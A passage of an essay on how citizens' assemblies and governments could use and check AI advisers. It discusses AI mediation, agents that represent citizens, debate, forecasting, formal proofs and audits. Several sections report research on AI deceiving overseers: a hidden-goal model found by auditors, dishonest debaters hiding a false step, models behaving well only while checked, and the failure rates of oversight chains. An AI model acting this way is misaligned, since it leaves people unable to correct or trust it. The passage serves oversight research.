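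A democratic plan could be fairly specific without settling what the world should look like after a singularity. For example, a country could hold an assembly now on what should happen if AI begins to do half of a company's research without close human direction. If the members recommended an automatic 60-day pause, parliament could put that into law, name an independent body to measure AI's share of the research, and require the company to give that body access. If the pause began, the same members could return within a fortnight to hear the evidence and advise parliament on whether to extend it. They would already know the subject, and nobody would have to send out 7,000 letters to recruit new members.

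Parliament could still repeal the law when the pause became expensive, much as Anthropic dropped its promise. But members would have to vote on the repeal in public, and voters could ask each of them to explain their vote.

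## Using AI to extend human understanding, and the problem of trusting it

Members of an assembly with two weeks to review a pause would almost certainly use AI to get through the evidence. The claim about a singularity concerns only unaided comprehension, so people who couldn't grasp the consequences alone might still understand them with AI's help.

Vinge's 1993 essay described "intelligence amplification", in which computers and networks improve people's own thinking, as another way to reach superhuman intelligence, and probably an easier one than AI. He thought that someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get top marks in any written intelligence test. He also complained that decision-support programs were too much like oracles, and wanted users to guide the programs as well as get information from them.

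Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be clearly safer than building AI, but was disappointed. He feared that amplified individuals would form a "rather sinister elite", since evolution has made people see competition as deadly, and he thought a machine built from scratch might be more benign.

One of his suggestions was to let people and computers enter chess tournaments as teams. In a 2005 online tournament of this kind, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers beat grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credited the amateurs' better method of working with the machines. Human partners were useful only while they could tell when the machine was wrong, and chess engines have since become so strong that a person who overrules one is usually making a mistake.

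### A mediator for small groups

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe a system that writes statements a group can agree on. They named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. A group of about five people takes a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and goes through four steps:

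- Each member privately writes a short opinion.
- One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these predictions to hold a simulated election and shows the group the leading candidates.
- The members rank the candidates, and each privately criticises the winner.
- The system writes revised statements, the members rank those too, and they finally choose between the best revised statement and the original winner.

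The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers gave one member of each of 75 groups some training and promised a generous bonus for every statement the group preferred. Members preferred the machine's statement to the person's 56 per cent of the time. The margin was modest, and professional mediators might have done better than these amateurs. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words against 105, but members still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length.

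Working with the machine raised agreement within the groups by about eight points on a scale from 0 (an even split) to 100 (unanimity). Agreement didn't change in groups that only read each other's opinions. However, opinions converged in a similar way in rounds where the human mediator had outperformed the machine, so the procedure may explain more of the convergence than the AI does.

The machine's statements gave weight to minority views as well as the majority's. People in the minority made up 29 per cent of the groups on average. By the researchers' measure, their views had about that much weight in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones.

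Tessler and colleagues then held a virtual assembly of 200 people representative of the British population. After three one-hour sessions, support for reducing the number of prisoners had risen from 60 to 75 per cent, while views on Brexit hadn't changed. The members heard no expert evidence, and the machine doesn't check facts, so if five people shared a false belief about AI, the machine could write them a clear and popular statement of that belief.

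Another objection is that the members never talked to one another. *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistics but argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democracy. People may be more candid when they write in private, but those who have never met may find it harder to trust one another when they have to carry out what they agreed.

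Larger groups would make the machine's work much harder to check. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* raises the problem of verifying a statement that combines a thousand opinions, some of which the system might have invented. It suggests dividing a thousand residents into 100 tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, combine these statements ten at a time, and then combine the ten results. A resident could check her table's statement against the opinions of its ten members, and the next statement against the ten table statements it combines. This seems sensible, but it still needs testing.

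On platforms with tens of thousands of users, algorithms affect the discussion well before anyone summarizes it. Nobody can read every contribution, so software has to choose which ones each person sees. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, found virtually no research on which algorithms should make that choice.

### Agents that speak for citizens

Other researchers have let AI do the deliberating. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an AI agent interviewed a person about a policy and then argued on her behalf with other agents, while another AI drafted the result. People could use such agents to take part in many more discussions, including some that rely on information a company or government can't share with the public.

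The study asked 746 Americans to try three ways of dividing an AI safety budget among four priorities. On average, they gave 7.6 out of 10 to joining the discussion themselves, 6.9 to being represented by an agent, and 6.1 to having a single AI interview them and write the policy alone.

Anthis and colleagues report that the agents closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and taking part directly, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68 per cent comes from a separate satisfaction questionnaire. On the ratings out of 10, the agents closed only about half the gap:

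(6.9 − 6.1) / (7.6 − 6.1) ≈ 0.53

Even the participants "taking part directly" talked to four AI agents, and nobody in the study deliberated with another person. The results therefore can't show how agents compare with a citizens' assembly. Participants split evenly on whether they would prefer an agent or a discussion with other people.

The team had also run almost 6,000 discussions among agents representing invented citizens. An agent pulled the budget further towards its citizen's wishes if the citizen told it to write more, cooperate less or state exact figures. Agents that spoke later had more influence, and agents built on Claude Opus 5 had more than those built on four rival models. In a real consultation, residents who knew these tricks, or who could afford a better agent, would have more say than their neighbours. Four-fifths of the human participants were at least moderately worried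 about this kind of manipulation.

Invented citizens were also probably too agreeable in an earlier trial, where agents wrote rules for large groups of cooperating AI systems. All 1,000 discussions ended in agreement at the earliest possible round, and real citizens rarely agree so quickly. The agents had no experience of their own to draw on. A language model can guess what a hospital porter might say about a computer failure, but a real porter may remember something that nobody has written down. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify human input, not replace it.

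### Debate before a human judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed another way for people to get help from AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue for opposing answers, and a human judge decides which has made the better case. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose, so that the judge could recognise a correct answer she couldn't have found herself.

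Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The debaters had read a short story. The judges had not, and had to choose between two answers to a question about it. The debaters could quote the story, and a program verified their quotations. Human judges chose correctly 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

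However, the judges could have understood the whole story if they had been allowed to read it. People judging a superintelligence might lack not only information but also the ability to understand it. Researchers at Google DeepMind later used weaker language models as judges and found that debate helped when the judge lacked a text that the debaters had. The results were more mixed when the judge and debaters had the same information.

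In 2025, Salman Rahman and colleagues tested debate on a more political subject, disputed claims about COVID-19. People who heard two AI systems argue were about 10 per cent more accurate in judging the claims than people who had a single AI adviser. The gain was about 15 per cent for people with mainstream views but only 5 per cent for sceptics, who most needed correcting.

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues studied how well AI models can oversee stronger ones. They gave models Elo ratings, like those of chess players, in four games where one model tries to oversee another. They then estimated how often a chain of overseers would succeed if each model checked a somewhat stronger one. When the last system was 400 points stronger than the first overseer, the estimated success rate was about 52 per cent for debate and between 9 and 14 per cent for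 the other games. The rates fell further as the gap widened. Even debate failed almost half the time, which is too often to rely on it for approving a superintelligence.

Debate can also fail when nobody can find the lie. Suppose a dishonest system supports its answer with 200 plausible steps, one of which is false. Its honest opponent may be sure that the answer is wrong but not know which step is false, so the judge has no reason to believe the opponent. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a form of debate and proved that it avoids this problem under certain mathematical assumptions, but they didn't test it on people.

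### Forecasts that people can score

Forecasting avoids some of these difficulties, because people can check the answer by waiting. A common measure is the Brier score. For each question, let p be the probability the forecaster gave, and let o be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is the average of

(p − o)²

and lower is better. A forecaster who gave 80 per cent to something that happened scores 0.04 for that question, while one who gave it 20 per cent scores 0.64.

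In October 2025, superforecasters still led the best language model on the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing test, scoring 0.081 to the model's 0.101 (lower is better). An AI entry finished eighth in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament of questions about current events, in summer 2025, and an AI system won the cup in 2026. The result of one tournament partly reflects luck, but the trend is clear enough that a government would be foolish to ignore AI forecasts of next month's events.

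Forecasts about a singularity are much harder to score. Tournament questions usually resolve within months, but a forecast about 2045 can't be scored before people have to act on it. Testing forecasts of rare events also takes many resolved questions. Suppose a system gives a probability of 1 per cent to events whose true probability is 3 per cent. Over 300 such forecasts, about nine of the events would happen instead of three. Nobody has 300 resolved questions about AI catastrophes.

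People can catch some mistakes in AI forecasts before the outcomes are known by checking whether the forecasts contradict one another. Using such checks, Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr found in 2023 that GPT-4 had predicted that some sports records would get worse over time, which is impossible. They also found that a superhuman chess engine gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions, although none of them could have beaten it. But a system can be perfectly consistent and still wrong about the chance of catastrophe.

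Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) proposes making forecasts as easy to get as search results and building tools for exploring what different choices might lead to. These exploration tools could be more useful to a citizens' assembly than a single probability. Members could use them to ask what would have to happen for a 60-day pause to backfire, and then ask human experts about each step.

### Answers that are easy to check

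Most people would need some time to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051. If someone suggests 83 and 97, they can check the answer in a minute, and the check works even if the person who suggested it is dishonest.

Mathematical proofs can work the same way if they are written in a language a computer can check. With a program called Lean, a mathematician states a theorem in formal terms, an AI searches for a proof, and the program's core checks every step against fixed rules. The core is small enough for people to inspect, and programmers have written independent versions of it. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used this method to solve three of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems, after people had translated them into Lean. AI systems have since written formal proofs of research results.

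A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what she thinks it means. If she declares that her numbers are natural numbers, for example, Lean gives 0 as the answer to 3 − 5, because natural numbers can't be negative. She could then receive a valid proof of a theorem she didn't mean to state. But the statement is usually far shorter than the proof, so she can ask several colleagues to read it.

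The method also applies to some safety questions. An AI might prove that a program sends data only to approved addresses. People would still have to decide which addresses to approve and check whether the hardware behaves as the proof assumes. Proving that a system will not harm anyone is much harder, because nobody has a formal definition of harm that covers everything people care about.

Checking an AI's proof can't settle a question of value. Suppose an assembly is deciding whether to accept a 1 per cent risk of extinction in return for ending most diseases by 2040. An AI could prove that a member who accepts two particular principles must also accept the gamble. If she finds the gamble appalling, she can give up one of the principles instead. The proof shows that she can't consistently hold both principles and reject the gamble, but she has to choose which of these three views to give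 up.

### The circle

This leaves the hardest cases unresolved. Citizens would turn to an AI adviser because they couldn't judge the consequences of superintelligence themselves. They would then have to judge the adviser, but the obvious way to do that is to check whether it is right about those same consequences. If they asked a second AI about the first, they would have to decide whether to trust the second.

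Unlike a doctor, an AI adviser on the singularity has no earlier cases for citizens to check, and they can't rely on how convincing it sounds either. In the June 2026 preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. In an earlier experiment with about 77,000 people in Britain, Hackenburg's team found that the methods that made AI more persuasive on political issues also tended to make it less accurate.

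This seems to contradict Khan's finding that more persuasive debaters led judges to the truth. The results probably differ because Khan's judges heard an equally persuasive opponent and could see which quotations were genuine, while people in the persuasion experiment talked to one AI with nobody to rebut it. This is a good reason never to let an assembly depend on a single AI adviser, however accurate it seems.

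Persuasive AI can also correct false beliefs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted for a couple of months. MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry that people who know AI can argue for anything may stop listening to it, even when it is right.

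### Ways of testing an adviser

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that an AI could earn trust through a record of accuracy on questions people can eventually check, and that this trust might extend to questions they can't. This is reasonable up to a point, since a system that often gets checkable questions wrong shouldn't be trusted on harder ones. But a good record is weaker evidence, because the system may have learned to be accurate only where its trainers could correct it, or may behave well only while people are checking. The record also may not apply to the developer's next model.

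Using several AI systems would help if they really were independent. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared a large number of language models in 2025 and found that on one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The models' developers use similar methods and much of the same text. An assembly would get more from three systems built by rivals in different countries than from ten built by one company. It should pay most attention when the systems disagree, because members then know which claim to examine.

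Auditors can also look inside a system instead of relying on its answers. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only talk to the model as an ordinary customer would, failed. Audits therefore need much deeper access than the public has. The test was easier than a real audit of a superintelligence would be, because the teams knew there was something to find and the model was much less capable.

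Forethought's *AI tools for collective epistemics* argues more broadly for building checking tools, because honesty may start to be rewarded if everyone can easily see who has been trustworthy. When a reader asked whether people would trust the underlying models to be free of subtle bias, Forethought replied that some uses might have to wait until people could. It proposed "epistemic virtue evals", which test how well a model reasons and informs.

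MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to build these tools early, for several reasons. Some difficult decisions will come before superintelligence can help with them. Officials need time to get used to a tool and to change the purchasing rules that keep it out of their offices. Developers are also shaping how AI advisers behave now, including whether they flatter a minister or challenge her.

Starting while AI systems still make mistakes that people can catch has a further advantage. Users can learn to recognise bad answers, and auditors can practise on systems that can't yet fool them. The risk is that people come to depend on a tool while it is harmless and keep using it after they can no longer check it.

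### What governments and citizens would need

Many public bodies aren't ready to run such tests. Weinberg (2026) argues in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that the main obstacles are political and bureaucratic. Governments lack staff who understand the tools, and they routinely waive their right to audit the suppliers' algorithms. There is no international standard for AI in deliberation, although there is one for monitoring electoral technology.

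He illustrates the danger with an imaginary consultation on health care that receives 15,000 responses in English, Spanish and Mandarin. Many of the Spanish responses are about whether undocumented residents can see a doctor. The AI puts them under "access and affordability", so its summary omits that concern. The organisers can't easily tell, because they are using AI to avoid reading all the responses.

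Weinberg would ban any tool that preserves unusual opinions less well than human summarisers do. Organisers could test a tool fairly cheaply before the real consultation by mixing 50 invented comments about one rare concern into 5,000 old ones and checking whether the concern appears in the summary.

In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) are more concerned with how AI affects the people taking part. They argue that assemblies are valuable partly because members practise seven abilities: self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability, collaboration, imagination and facilitation. For each ability, they distinguish uses of AI that strengthen it from uses that replace it. For example, live translation lets two members argue directly, while an AI that drafts a member's speech does some of her thinking for her. Similarly, an AI can generate questions that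 help people imagine the future, or it can describe the future and leave them to react.

By this standard, agents that deliberate for people are among the worst uses. The budget study slightly supports this. Participants changed their own allocations by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they joined the discussion and 13.9 points when an agent represented them. But Chwalisz and colleagues present the wider benefit of exercising these abilities as a hypothesis and want more research to measure it, and nobody yet knows how much ability a person loses when an AI writes the first draft.

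The concern is especially serious for superintelligence because people need practice weighing claims to be able to judge an AI adviser. If the adviser did all the weighing for them, it would gradually become harder for them to judge.

*Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy* (De Liddo, Anastasiou and Buckingham Shum, 2026) describes a tool closer to what Chwalisz and colleagues want. It turns a meeting transcript into a map of the arguments, which people can examine and discuss online. People who attended the meeting can see whether the map has left out their points.

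### What people can delegate

How far people can safely rely on AI depends on whether they can check the result and on whether the task requires knowledge or authority:

| Task | How far to rely on AI | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Translating or explaining a technical report | Heavily | Compare samples with the original |
| Finding a formal proof | Almost completely | Make sure the theorem says what they meant |
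| Drafting a statement for a small group | Heavily | Let every member object and ask for changes |
| Forecasting events in the coming months | Heavily, if the system has a good record | Keep scores and compare several systems |
| Suggesting outcomes that nobody has listed | Freely | Decide which ones to investigate |
| Forecasting the world after a singularity | As one argument among several | Examine the assumptions and hear rival forecasts |
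| Deciding what risk is acceptable and whose interests count | Only to clarify the choice | Make the decision |
| Deciding how much power an AI adviser should have | Only to provide information for auditors | Set the limits and keep the ability to withdraw them |

Members of an assembly don't have to understand everything an AI adviser knows to ask what would follow if it were wrong, or to refuse to make an irreversible decision based on its word alone. Refusing would sometimes mean rejecting good advice, and the delay could be terrible if the adviser had found a way to save millions of lives. But citizens who can't yet tell good advice from bad would be taking a much larger gamble if they promised to follow all of it.

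Some decisions also can't wait until AI can give better advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that the United States and China each have some chance of developing superintelligence first. Both might now prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of having all of it, so they could agree to share. Once one of them had won, it would have little reason to share, even if its AI gave excellent advice.
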